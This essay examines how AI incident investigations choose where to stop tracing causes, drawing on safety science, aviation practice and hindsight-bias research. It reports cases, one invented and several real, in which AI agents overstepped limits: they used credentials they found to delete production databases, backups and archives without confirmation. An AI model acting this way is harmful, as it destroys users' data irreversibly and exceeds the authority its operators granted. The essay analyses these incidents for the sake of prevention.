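# Where AI incident investigations should stop tracing causes

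## Why the search for causes has no natural end

An AI incident investigation is an inquiry into how an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Companies investigate their own products, and regulators, insurers, courts and journalists also run inquiries. Most of the methods come from aviation, nuclear power and industrial safety. AI investigators have also inherited a problem that investigators in those fields never solved: every cause they find has causes of its own, so somebody has to decide where to stop looking.

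In an invented case, an accounting firm subscribes to a filing service with a built-in AI agent, a language model that can run commands on a computer as well as write text. The office manager asks the agent to clear the duplicates out of the client archive. Four minutes later, 9,000 files are gone, including the only signed copies of several years of tax returns.

Why did the agent delete them? It treated files with the same name as copies, and the firm gives every client's return the same name. Why could it delete them permanently? The filing company had given it an access key that allowed permanent deletion, because the cloud storage supplier issued such keys by default. Why did nobody have to confirm the deletion? The filing company had removed the confirmation step in the spring, after customers complained about interruptions. Why did the model not ask anyway? In training, its developer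 had rewarded finished tasks and given little credit for stopping to check. Why did testing not catch that? The developer's test team had asked for money to study destructive actions, but the money was not due until the following year. Why did the developer release the model before then? A competitor had just released one. Why was the developer free to do so? No law required the tests, and the legislature had dropped a bill that would have, partly because it feared foreign competition.

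Each of these answers is true in the story and identifies a cause without which the files would probably still exist. Nothing in the facts makes any of these causes the last one.

The case is not far-fetched. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* concerns an agent that also destroyed a year of lecture notes. Reporters already halt at different links, too. When an agent deleted 48,000 files in September 2026, Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, put the agent and its apology in the headline, while SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* gave a file-system feature as the reason. (A junction is a folder that points to another folder.)

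The search for causes has no natural end because something usually counts as a cause if the event would not have happened without it. Leplat and Rasmussen (1984), in *Analysis of Human Errors in Industrial Incidents and Accidents*, diagram this test by writing X → Y when Y would not have occurred without X, and X1, X2 → Y when Y needed both. Their example is a lorry driver whose usual vehicle has broken down. He takes an unfamiliar replacement with faulty brakes, and the lorry leaves overloaded. Roadworks close his normal route, and the detour has a steep slope he does not expect. The slope, load and brakes together make him lose control on a bend, and he hits a wall.

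Removing any one of those three conditions would have broken the sequence. But each condition had necessary conditions of its own. If the crash required the detour and the detour required the roadworks, then the crash also required the roadworks and everything the roadworks required. With only two necessary conditions behind each event, the tenth step back adds 1,024 conditions to the diagram. Leplat and Rasmussen concluded that how far back to go is a matter of practical judgement and depends on the purpose of the analysis. Rasmussen later used the term "stop rule" for the criterion, stated or unstated, by which an investigator ends the search.

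Ordinary intuition probably doesn't provide a stable stopping point either. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people to judge chains of events in which an AI system and a human both contributed to a harm. When the human set only the goal, or set nothing, participants attributed more of the causation to the AI. When the human set both the goal and the means, they attributed more to the human, even though the human was further from the outcome. Swapping the two roles made participants see the human as more causal, even where both performed the same action. Participants also rated the developer as highly causal despite its distance from the outcome, which reduced the causation they attributed to the user but did not change what they attributed to the AI. People's choice of cause therefore depends on who occupies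 each link in the chain, not just on which link is nearest to the harm.

### Terms and roles

An incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system led to harm. A near miss could have caused harm but did not. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares definitions and finds that laws and databases draw this line in different places. Luck alone can determine whether an event is an incident or a near miss. If the storage supplier in the invented case had happened to keep copies that it could restore at once, the deletion would have been a near miss with the same causes.

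A contributing cause is a condition or act that made the incident more likely or worse, whether or not it was sufficient alone. The shared file names and the missing confirmation step both qualify. A root cause is the cause that the investigator treats as fundamental and where the investigation ends. Many safety scientists reject the idea of a root cause, and the definitions collected in *Methods for accident investigation* (Sklet, 2002) help explain why. A chemical-industry safety centre defined a root cause as the most basic reason for an incident, the US Department of Energy as a factor whose correction would prevent a recurrence, and the safety researcher Urban Kjellén as a lack of adequate management control. The missing confirmation step is a reasonable candidate under the Department of Energy's definition, but under Kjellén's the root cause must be a management failure, regardless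 of what the investigators find. Sklet also passes on the advice of another safety writer, Trevor Kletz, to avoid the word "cause" and talk about what might have prevented the accident.

Safety scientists call the people or systems in direct contact with an event the sharp end, and the managers, designers and regulators who shaped their conditions the blunt end. In the lorry crash, the driver is at the sharp end. In the case of the deleted archive, the office manager and a piece of software are both there. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces the work of the psychologist James Reason, who compared the blunt end's contribution to germs that lie dormant in a body. He later used the term latent conditions for the weaknesses that decisions about design, training or money leave in a system, which have no effect until other events combine with them.

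Four roles recur in AI incidents. The model is the trained system. The developer is the organisation that trained it. The deployer is the organisation that built the model into a product or process and put it to use. The user is the person or organisation that gave the system its task or relied on its output.

A real deletion shows who fills these roles in practice. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent was doing a routine task for PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. The model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the agent product was Cursor, and PocketOS was the user. PocketOS's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was working in a test environment when it hit a credential mismatch. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume at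 Railway, PocketOS's cloud host. The volume held the live database and its backups, and the deletion took nine seconds.

Railway fits none of the four roles, since it neither trained the model nor sold the agent. But the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page lists its interface for outside programs as a system implicated in the incident, and Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, supports that listing. Railway's dashboard gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, while the older interface that the agent called deleted at once. Software suppliers can therefore be causes, and so can regulators, through what they require or do not require. An organisation can also hold more than one role. Railway offers customers its own AI agent, which makes it a deployer in any incident involving that product, and Anthropic is both developer and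 deployer of Claude Code, the agent in the 48,000-file deletion.

### Four directions

An investigator can trace the causes of any incident back in time, up through organisations, down into the model, or sideways to other firms. These directions overlap (an old decision was also some manager's decision), but in each one the investigator needs different evidence and meets a different obstacle.

Tracing causes back in time means asking when each condition arose and why nobody removed it. The sociologist Vaughan did this for the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia. In both cases she found that, over years, engineers saw parts depart from expected performance and repeatedly redefined the departures as normal. An investigator who began with the final launch decision would have missed nearly all of this. In the invented case, tracing back leads to the spring, when the filing company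 dropped its confirmation step.

Investigators can trace an incident's causes from the person at the keyboard through managers and executives to regulators and legislators. Accident investigators have looked steadily higher over the decades. Sklet describes a shift from accepting front-line error or technical failure as the explanation to naming weaknesses in government policy as root causes. Reason held that people in higher positions have greater potential to create latent conditions, so his theory predicts that looking higher will be productive. It also predicts that there will always be more to find. Larouzee and Le Coze report his view that any accident analysis is likely to reveal latent conditions, and that deeper investigations dwell on them more. Finding another latent condition is therefore not evidence that the investigation is making progress.

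Tracing causes inside the model has no close equivalent in the lorry crash. A mechanic can remove and inspect the brakes, but a model's tendency to press on when it should ask comes from training, and nobody wrote it down as a rule. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, argue that agent incidents can arise from the system's design, its context and the cognitive demands of the task. Testing these possibilities takes activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools, and the developer and deployer hold much of this. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), on insurance for AI agents, suggests that outsiders are unlikely to find the underlying causes soon, because researchers disagree about how reliable the tools for reading a model's internal workings are, and using them requires access that raises trade-secret and security concerns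 for the developer.

The causes of the PocketOS deletion were mostly spread across several companies. The token sat on PocketOS's machine, Railway had issued it, and Cursor's product used it. Crane says he created it to manage web domains and had no warning that it could also delete data. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed but concedes that Railway's process for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious. No single firm held all of this information. Sidhu and colleagues observe that the signals for detecting incidents are similarly scattered across partner companies, cloud providers and downstream developers. An investigator may therefore have to trace causes into other firms, and further progress then depends on whether those firms, which may expect a lawsuit, are willing to help.

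The people who described this deletion stopped tracing its causes at different points. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry with AI-generated text in its incident monitor, attributes the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision". Crane called it a Cursor failure, a Railway failure and a backup failure, and put off the question of the model's responsibility. He did not list his own company, which had stored the token where the agent could find it. Railway's chief executive, quoted in Leib's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026), spoke of a "rogue customer AI" holding a token with full permissions, but also admitted that the old interface lacked the delay. None of them discussed how Anthropic had trained the model.

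### Stopping too early and too late

Many inquiries stop too early, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) wrote in *Why The Accident Occurred*. They find the technical flaw, connect it to somebody's mistake and go no further. The remedies are then limited to repairing the part and retraining or replacing the person. Worse, the repair leaves everyone with "the belief that the problem is solved". Two shuttle losses justified the Board's concern. Challenger was lost in 1986 after years of erosion in its booster seals, and Columbia in 2003 after years of debris strikes from insulating foam. The parts were unrelated, but Vaughan found the same history of misread and ignored warnings behind both losses.

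An investigation that stops early also tends to blame whoever was closest to the failure. In *Reconstructing human contribution to accidents*, the safety scientist Dekker objects that human error needs to be explained by the tools, tasks and working conditions that produced it, and does not itself explain a failure. Dekker also argues elsewhere that operators who expect punishment learn to avoid getting caught and stop reporting safety problems, so the next investigator has less information.

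With AI agents, the party closest to the harm may be the agent, and investigators may be tempted to stop there because it readily produces a confession. When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed the rules it had broken, starting with an admission that it had guessed. Text that a model writes afterwards is weak evidence of what produced its earlier action. Even if every line were accurate, an inquiry that ended there would point to a better-behaved model or a stricter instruction, and Crane says that instructions against destructive actions were already in place. Railway's interface would still have deleted the volume for anyone holding that token, including an ordinary script with a bug in it. Investigators who look one firm further along find a fix that works whatever the caller is. Railway made that fix within days by adding the 48-hour delay to the old interface.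 By then it had also recovered the data from separate disaster backups.

Stopping too late causes different problems, which the safety literature complains about less. One is that investigators may reach findings nobody can support. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) includes a worked case in which a regulator has only partial access to an AI system. The regulator can use a substitute model to show that the harmful behaviour is systematic, but cannot independently tell whether the cause lies in the model or in the material fed to it. A regulator who then blamed a defect in training would be guessing, and the developer's lawyers could challenge the finding.

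Other late findings are well supported but useless. Leplat and Rasmussen complained that statistical studies of work accidents ended in advice such as better education or more effective maintenance, which is very hard to put into practice. They were criticizing a method that groups cases together too soon, but an investigator can reach similarly impractical findings by tracing one case too far. The finding that "competition between developers was too intense" applies to the deleted archive and to every other AI incident that year. It also attributes the incident to so many parties that the filing company, which could restore its confirmation step right away, may feel no particular duty to do so.

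Deeper investigation also takes time that could go to other incidents. In Kjellén's scheme, which Sklet reproduces, a supervisor looks into every reported event immediately, a problem-solving group takes up a selection of serious ones, and an independent commission investigates only on rare occasions, when the actual or potential loss is high.

How far an investigation should trace causes depends a good deal on who will read the findings. The accounting firm can do nothing about its country's lack of a law on testing. A legislative committee could do a lot about it, but would have little use for a paragraph about file names.

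## Fixing the purpose and the stop rule before the inquiry begins

Three people might order separate inquiries into the deleted archive. The filing company's head of engineering wants to prevent another deletion, the accounting firm's lawyer wants to know who should pay, and a researcher at the model's developer wants to understand why the agent treated files with the same name as copies. They could all use the same logs and still have good reason to stop at different causes.

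Rasmussen (1991), in *Event analysis and the problem of causality*, argued that identifying the causes of an accident afterwards depends on a pragmatic stop rule, and that this has ethical and legal implications as well as theoretical ones. In 1990 he wrote that investigators typically stop when they run out of information, reach a familiar kind of fault that seems a reasonable explanation, or reach something they know how to cure (summarised in Cedergren and Petersen, 2011, *Prerequisites for learning from accident investigations*).

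All of these depend on the investigator at least as much as on the accident. The Human Diver's *Stop Rules* (2026), an essay from a firm that trains divers in safety, retells Rasmussen's illustration. People in a region of wooden houses with open wiring will accept a short circuit as the explanation for a house fire, while people in a region of brick houses will want to know why the fuse did not blow.

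Rasmussen also linked the stopping point to the investigator's purpose. Someone who wants an explanation works back until the events look familiar. Someone who wants a culprit works back to a person who did something wrong and had control over their actions. Someone who wants a remedy looks for a place where a change would have broken the sequence. For the deleted archive, the explanation may be the agent's confusion about file names, the culprit may be the manager who removed the confirmation step, and the best remedy may be a storage key that cannot delete anything permanently.

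Ethical and legal problems start when readers mistake a finding about prevention for a finding of fault. The easiest part of a system to fix may not be where anyone did wrong. If the storage supplier could protect every customer by changing one default setting, a report on prevention should list that setting near the top. A lawyer might then read this as a finding that the supplier was at fault, even though every other supplier used the same default.

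### Three inquiries into one death

*One event, three investigations* (Wrigstad, Bergström and Gustafson, 2017) compared three Swedish inquiries into one hospital death and found that they had all stopped in much the same place. If an inquiry's purpose determines where it stops, bodies with different purposes should stop in different places.

A patient was recovering from heart valve surgery in October 2010 when her intensive care unit ran short of beds. Doctors moved her to the cardiology unit for the night, where a nurse later found her lifeless. The hospital investigated the case for four months and wrote a 14-page report. The National Board of Health and Welfare, which had to check whether the hospital had met its legal duties, took 24 months and wrote 18 pages. The Swedish Accident Investigation Authority, which investigates accidents in fields from aviation to mining, took 33 months,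 consulted five specialists and wrote 81 pages.

The hospital and the accident authority each named four causes, including a poor handover and the lack of a routine for patients lodged in another unit. All of these causes arose in the roughly six hours between the transfer and the death. The health board added none. Nobody traced a cause to the national health system, although the health board called bed shortages a recurring problem. The accident authority found 17 incident reports about heart monitoring in that unit and noted that the monitor's manual ran to 366 pages, but it accepted the manufacturer's view that the equipment had worked and concentrated on how managers controlled the staff.

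This case concerns a single death, and the hospital and the accident authority both set out to establish what happened, why it happened, and how to avoid a recurrence. The hospital's report is also normally a main source for the authorities that investigate after it. So I would not call the case a refutation of Rasmussen. It does suggest that investigators who ask a question as open as "why did it happen?" stop out of habit, and that an inquiry can take eight times as long without tracing causes any further back from the event.

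### Six stop rules

*On the Stop Rule in accident investigations* (2014) quotes the safety scientist Erik Hollnagel's complaint that most investigators leave their stop rule vague or unstated. Six stop rules are nevertheless common.

Many investigators stop at a familiar explanation. This is defensible because familiar explanations draw on experience, most ordinary faults have ordinary causes, and an investigator who reopened every one would never finish a report. But what counts as familiar depends on the audience, as the house fire shows, and people have had only a few years to get used to AI agents. "The model hallucinated" may satisfy a newspaper reader, but an engineer who has built AI agents will want to know how a hallucinated file name could reach a delete command.

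Stopping at an available remedy suits an inquiry into prevention, because every finding comes with something to do about it. But the inquiry then leaves causes without a known remedy out of its findings, which gives people little reason to look for one. The filing company can easily restore a confirmation step. A model's tendency to continue when it should ask is harder to change, so investigators who follow this rule may mention it only as background in one report after another.

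A court has to stop at a responsible party. Somebody must compensate the accounting firm, and a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it. But this stop rule works badly for an inquiry meant to prevent further incidents, because the search ends as soon as it finds a responsible party, and the conditions that party worked under stay in place for whoever comes next. Rasmussen warned that causal accounts draw attention to the people directly involved in the events, even though those people may have had little control over what happened.

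Internal investigators tend to stop where their organisation's authority ends. A company cannot give its supplier orders and often cannot see the supplier's records, so a finding about the supplier may be both weak and useless. But the causes of an incident can lie outside the company. The Human Diver describes a construction firm whose client often put it under pressure, which led to errors and accidents. The firm's incident reports never mentioned the client. In the PocketOS deletion, an inquiry by any one of the firms would have missed most of what happened if it had stopped where that firm's authority ended. Public bodies have similar limits. Swedish law lets the accident authority address its recommendations only to regulators.

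Other investigators work through a method's list of categories and stop at the end. Two people with the same list will examine much the same causes, a reader can check what they covered, and nobody can skip the heading on management unnoticed. But investigators easily miss a cause that has no heading, a problem Hollnagel sums up as "what you look for is what you find". He and Macleod, writing for IChemE, the chemical engineers' institution, add that the accident models behind such methods are rarely visible. A method such as AcciMap, which has a level for government, at least prompts investigators to ask whether government contributed.

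A better list may change less than its designers hope. Cedergren and Petersen sorted every sentence that gave a cause in 35 railway accident reports that three Scandinavian investigation boards issued in 2008 and 2009. Depending on the board, 68% to 78% of the causes concerned equipment, physical processes or front-line staff. Company management accounted for 19% to 27%, and regulators, government and dealings between organisations for 3% to 5%. The proportions hardly differed between boards, although two used formal methods and the third used none.

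The number of causes did differ, with a median of 78 per report at one board and 6 at the board without a formal method. Cedergren and Petersen suggest that the investigators, most of whom had technical or operational backgrounds, looked for causes within their own expertise. Nobody knows what the right proportions would be, and a count of sentences is a poor measure of how much each cause mattered. Still, the comparison gives no sign that a formal method leads investigators to causes higher up the organisation, so it is worth asking who will use the list.

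Another stop rule, which every investigator obeys in the end, is to stop when the evidence, time or money runs out. Stopping when the evidence runs out keeps guesses out of the report, but whoever controls the logs and the budget also controls where the inquiry ends. If the filing company keeps its agent's logs for 30 days and the accountants complain on day 40, the investigators have lost much of their evidence before they start. Money is short even at national boards. None of the three Scandinavian boards had more than four railway investigators, and their staff sometimes struggled to finish within 12 months. *The context and habits of accident investigation practices*, a survey of 108 Swedish investigators, found that they too considered staffing rather scarce.

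Hollnagel's list also includes some less respectable stop rules. An investigator may stop because the explanation brings relief, because it is politically convenient, or because the next step would be uncomfortable. Nobody who orders an inquiry would put those reasons in writing, which is a decent argument for requiring a written stop rule before the inquiry begins.

### What 22 investigators said they did

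For *What you find is not always what you fix*, Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2010) interviewed 22 Swedish accident investigators to see how closely their work matched an ideal in which an investigator identifies the causes and then fixes them. The team's later report, *Olycksutredning och sedan* (Lundberg, Rollenhagen and colleagues, 2012), lists six investigators in health care, four in roads, three each in rail, shipping and nuclear power, and three at the Swedish Work Environment Authority.

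According to The Human Diver, investigators most often said they stopped when they reached a level where they could formulate a remedial action. The 2010 paper calls this the level of "preventable causes". Hutchinson's summary of the study, also titled *What you find is not always what you fix*, lists several other answers. Some investigators stopped when they had ticked off all the facts or when the chain of events seemed complete. Others stopped after describing factors three steps up from the event, or once they had about five fixes. Limits of three steps or five fixes are easy to check, but a factor four steps up is not inherently less important than one three steps up.

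The investigators believed that they followed the ideal. Their own descriptions pointed to a good many other influences on what they recommended:

- They could recommend only what they understood and had the time and money to study.
- They had difficulty reaching everyone involved, particularly people outside their own company.
- Managers did not always welcome criticism, which made it harder to examine management.
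- Some recommendations supported changes that the organisation was already considering.
- Cost ruled out some remedies, and in some cases somebody else chose which ones to carry out.
- Remedies that were easy to understand and known to work had an advantage, even over ones that suited the problem better.

No investigator mentioned poor methods as a constraint, Hutchinson notes, which fits the similar proportions in the Scandinavian rail reports.

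The 2012 report also describes how people responded to the recommendations they received. They sometimes objected to the cost, demanded a stronger justification, or did not think safety was so important. Lundberg and colleagues point out that an inquiry could examine a balanced set of causes and still produce lopsided changes if one type of remedy was never adopted.

The study interviewed only twenty-two people in one country, so it cannot show how common each stop rule is, and it records what investigators say they do, not what they were observed doing. It is more convincing in showing that most influences on investigators resembled the causes of organisational accidents, such as shortages, pressure from above and information that isn't passed on, more than they resembled faulty reasoning. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel accepted that choosing a reasonable fix within such limits may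 be sensible. They were more worried that if many investigations stop at preventable causes, nobody can use the reports to see the big picture. That loss could be serious for AI agents, because some important causes may have no practical remedy yet and would be left out of the reports.

### Keeping safety and liability apart

Aviation separates the work of prevention from the work of assigning blame. *Annex 13* (2024), the standard from ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, makes prevention the sole objective of a state's accident investigators, who do not apportion blame or liability. ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015) requires any proceedings about blame or liability to be separate from the safety investigation.

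The separation helps investigators get evidence because it eases the fear of punishment, which Dekker argued stops people from reporting problems. *Accident Investigators Are the Guardians of Public Safety*, an article in *Air and Space Law*, credits the no-blame purpose and rules on independence with letting investigators review crucial evidence.

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) issues a finding of "probable cause" after an accident, and a federal statute keeps the Board's reports out of suits for damages. AOPA's *The impact of NTSB reports in civil litigation* argues that without this bar, the Board would act as judge and jury on an incomplete record. AOPA represents aircraft owners and pilots, who have an interest in the matter, but it also points out that lawsuits have sometimes brought out further facts and led to a different finding of fault.

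Under the Board's regulation, eCFR's *§ 835.2 Definitions*, nobody may use the Board's accident report, which contains the probable cause, in a suit for damages. The bar does not cover the investigator's factual report, and the Board does not object if a court admits that report as evidence.

Courts have disagreed about how much of an NTSB report can be admitted as evidence. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a case in which the court struck the report even though one side argued that it had relied only on factual findings. Other courts had admitted large portions of NTSB reports, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, in *In Re Air Crash Disaster at Sioux City, Iowa* (1991), thought the interpretation that allowed this was improbable on its face.

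The statute covers only the Board, but an AI incident investigator can still separate the facts from the analysis. A factual record of the deleted archive would give the time of each deletion, the permissions on the key and the date the filing company dropped its confirmation step. In a separate analysis, the investigator would judge which of these mattered most for preventing another deletion. If a dispute follows, both sides can argue from the same facts without treating the analysis as a verdict.

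### Blameless reviews and the accountability objection

Software engineers adopted this purpose without the legal protection. In a blameless review, the people involved in an outage describe what they did, what they saw and what they expected to happen, and their employer promises not to punish them for it. John Allspaw, then at the online marketplace Etsy, did much to popularise the practice in 2012, drawing on Dekker's work. Google's handbook for its reliability engineers traces the practice to health care and aviation. Reviewers assume that people acted sensibly on what they knew, so when an engineer types a destructive command, they ask why it looked right to the engineer and why the system accepted it.

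But an employer's promise does not bind a court, and the reviewers usually work for the organisation whose decisions they are examining. This strengthens the objection that inquiries without blame can let organisations escape accountability. The physicians Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost made a version of this objection about hospitals in 2009. They supported the no-blame approach for innocent slips, but argued that clinicians who persistently ignore a sound safety rule, such as washing their hands, should face penalties.

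I think the objection is stronger against companies than against individuals. Two reasons to spare engineers blame are that fear keeps them quiet and that they seldom control the conditions they work in. A company's directors do control those conditions. If the filing company announces that the deletion had "systemic causes" and that nobody was at fault, it gives itself a protection meant for its staff.

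A defender of blameless review can answer that the report may still name companies and decisions and give every remedy an owner and a deadline, leaving only punishment and compensation to others. That is a good answer where other bodies can handle those. Aviation can hold inquiries without blame because courts and regulators can pursue liability separately. An AI company that holds a blameless review but keeps the logs from everyone outside has adopted aviation's blameless inquiry without the outside scrutiny needed to pursue liability.

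### Writing the terms of reference

The purpose and the stop rule are easier to settle before anyone knows whom the findings will embarrass. They usually go in the terms of reference, a short document in which whoever orders the inquiry sets out its task and limits. If the filing company ordered an inquiry into the deleted archive, the terms might read as follows.

| Matter | Terms for the deleted archive |
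|---|---|
| Purpose | To prevent further unwanted deletions. The investigators will not assess liability, and the accounting firm remains free to bring a claim. |
| Period | From the day the storage supplier issued the access key to the last attempt to recover the files. |
| Parties covered | The filing company, the storage supplier, the model's developer and the accounting firm. |
| Access | All agent logs and product change records, and interviews with staff. Written questions to the other parties, with a list of any they decline to answer. |
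| Changes of scope | The investigators may widen the scope. Only the company's board may narrow it, in writing, and the report will include its reasons. |
| Stop rule | Stop following a line of causes when a further answer would not change any recommendation, or when the available evidence cannot settle the answer. Record which of these applied. |

The period an inquiry covers deserves more thought than it usually gets, because the opening date rules out everything earlier. In the Swedish hospital case, the hospital's chart of events began on the day of surgery, so it left out the history of the bed shortage. If an inquiry into the archive deletion covered only events from that morning onward, it would leave out the filing company's removal of the confirmation step in the spring.

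An inquiry can cover a party that it has no power to compel. The filing company cannot force the model's developer to explain how it rewarded finished tasks in training, but it can ask and publish any refusal. Readers then know that the tracing stopped because the developer withheld information. Access matters just as much when the investigators come from outside, as the limits on the outside review of the Hugging Face incident will show.

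Investigators need some freedom to widen the scope because early evidence often points to something nobody had in mind when writing the terms. Narrowing the scope is more suspect, given what the Swedish investigators said about managers and criticism. In *Identifying 'Investigative Blind Spots'*, Woltjer, Lundberg and Josefsson use the title phrase for organisational factors that impede or otherwise affect an investigation. Whoever drafts the terms can look for some of these factors in advance, for instance by checking whether the lead investigator reports to the manager who approved the product.

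Nobody can name the final cause before the inquiry starts, so a written stop rule has to be a condition that investigators can apply as they go. They may change the condition if it proves to be a poor one, provided they say so. The Human Diver recommends that investigators report where they stopped and why, and readers can judge that explanation better if they can compare it with a rule written beforehand. The terms of the inquiry should also specify who may reopen it. AOPA notes that the NTSB never officially closes an investigation and can revisit its probable cause when new evidence appears. An AI company could make the same commitment in one sentence, but it would also have to keep the logs.

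## Reconstructing decisions without hindsight

Investigators of the deleted archive will read the filing company's old messages knowing that 9,000 files were later lost, which the people who wrote the messages did not know. This knowledge can distort two separate judgements. Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge a known outcome as more foreseeable than it was, so an investigator with this bias will think an engineer should have seen the deletion coming. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge the same decision more harshly when it turned out badly. An investigator may agree that the risk looked tiny and still mark the engineer down because the files are gone.

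### The experiments behind the two biases

The standard demonstration of hindsight bias is psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003). He gave students at two Israeli universities a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and four possible outcomes. One group estimated the probability of each outcome from the account alone. Four other groups read the same account plus a sentence saying how the event had ended, with a different ending for each group. Students who were told no ending gave a British victory a 34% chance, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. In all 24 such comparisons, across several events, students gave an outcome a higher probability when told it had happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

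In a second experiment, 80 students learned the outcome and then had to answer as if they had not. Their estimates still rose by 9.2 points. Another 94 students tried to guess how other students, who did not know the outcome, had answered. Those who knew the outcome guessed 8.7 points higher than those who did not. Investigators face a similar task, because they have to work out what somebody else could have foreseen.

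Later replications have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in a catalogue of replications, lists one success with 890 participants and two failures, from 2024 and 2025. The successful one found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. A 2004 meta-analysis by Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations across 95 studies of hindsight bias. At that size, about 65% of people who know the outcome would give it a higher probability than the average person who does not. The bias is therefore moderate, and some investigators may not show it at all.

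Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, tested whether an outcome changes people's opinion of a decision even when they know the odds. In one of their cases, a physician decides to operate on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would probably add five years to his life but kills 8% of patients. Twenty students rated decisions like this from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The decision averaged 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Of the eight students who answered a follow-up question, seven said that outcomes should not count, but those seven still showed the bias.

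Twenty students is a small sample, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. It found effects of 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, well above the average for hindsight bias.

Knowing the outcome can bias professionals' judgments too. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 practising anaesthetists to review 21 cases that had ended in injury. They wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one cut the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28. An AI company's reviewers may well judge an engineer less harshly after a near miss than after an incident,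 even if she did the same things.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested judgements about a precaution. They played 76 Stanford students a half-hour recording about a city with a new drawbridge. Debris could lodge under the bridge in winter and cause a flood, which would do $1 million of damage. An operator who could raise the bridge would cost $100,000 a year. American courts often judge such choices by Judge Learned Hand's formula, under which a party should take a precaution if its burden B is less than the probability of injury P multiplied by the loss L:

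B < P × L

The operator was worth hiring if the yearly chance of a flood exceeded 10%. Some students heard the evidence as a planning committee, before any flood, and 24% of them would have hired the operator. The rest heard nearly identical evidence as jurors after a flood, and 57% held the city liable for not hiring one.

### How an obvious warning ends the search

Fischhoff's students also rated how relevant each fact was to the way the war ended. Students who knew no outcome gave the fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" an average of 4.3 out of 7, while those who believed the British had won gave it 5.8. Warnings also seem more relevant to people who know what followed. In *Hindsight bias*, an introduction to his early work, Fischhoff credits the historian Roberta Wohlstetter with showing how the bias led people to blame the navy's commander at Pearl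 Harbor for missing signals that were buried in noise.

Reconstructing a decision without hindsight can change where an investigation stops. Suppose that eleven days before the accounting firm lost its archive, the filing company's monitoring software had flagged a clean-up job for another customer, in which the agent deleted an unusual number of files. The on-call engineer closed the alert within a minute. If she had opened the job's transcript, she would have seen that the agent treated files as copies if they had the same name.

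If the alert looked like hundreds of harmless ones, closing it was an ordinary decision, and the investigator has to keep going and find out who set the alert threshold and how many alerts one person had to handle. If the alert obviously meant that customers were losing files, only carelessness seems to explain why she closed it, and so the loss. That explanation satisfies several of the common stop rules at once, because it is familiar, identifies a responsible party, and comes with a remedy (retraining her).

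Hindsight can also make an investigation run too long. Once the files are gone, the supplier's default key and the decision to drop the confirmation step both look reckless, and an investigator can keep collecting "missed warnings" until the budget runs out.

### Which remedies work

Warning people about hindsight bias does very little to reduce it. In Kamin and Rachlinski's experiment, the judge told one of two groups of jurors that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of ways the event could have gone differently. In that group 56% held the city liable, against 58% in the other. In earlier studies that they review, researchers had asked people to try harder, paid them for unbiased answers or told them about the bias, all without success. People did somewhat better when they had to state reasons why the outcome might have been different. Kamin and Rachlinski suspect that their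 instruction failed partly because the jurors only had to imagine the alternatives. They knew of no technique that removed the bias completely.

An assurance that "we have taken care to avoid hindsight" is not worth much. Keeping the outcome from the reviewers is better, but hard to arrange. Hugh and Dekker, in *Hindsight bias and outcome bias in the social construction of medical negligence*, describe the difficulty in radiology. An expert who receives an X-ray from a lawyer immediately wonders what somebody missed on it. Only a reviewer who comes across the film without warning, in a stack of routine ones, is in the original radiologist's position. A similar proposal exists for pathologists' slides, but Hugh and Dekker report that hardly anyone follows it in Australian negligence cases.

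### Rebuilding the decision

AI investigators can use the same remedies if they plan for them before everyone involved has heard the whole story. Their first job is to build a timeline of what each party knew at each moment. It should distinguish what people had read, what they could have looked up, and what a computer had only recorded. Part of the timeline for the deleted archive might look like this.

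| When | Who | Had read | Could have looked up | In the records, unread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | Product manager | Complaints about the confirmation step | How often customers had used that step to cancel a deletion | Nothing relevant |
| 11 days before the loss | On-call engineer | An alert with a job number and a count of deleted files | The job's transcript, in about 20 minutes | The agent's remark that files with the same name were copies |
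| Day of the loss | Office manager | The agent's message that it was removing duplicates | The list of files, while the job ran | The key's permission to delete permanently |

Documents from before the loss are better evidence of what people expected than interviews are, because people misremember their expectations. Fischhoff describes a study in which people predicted the results of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Months later, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened.

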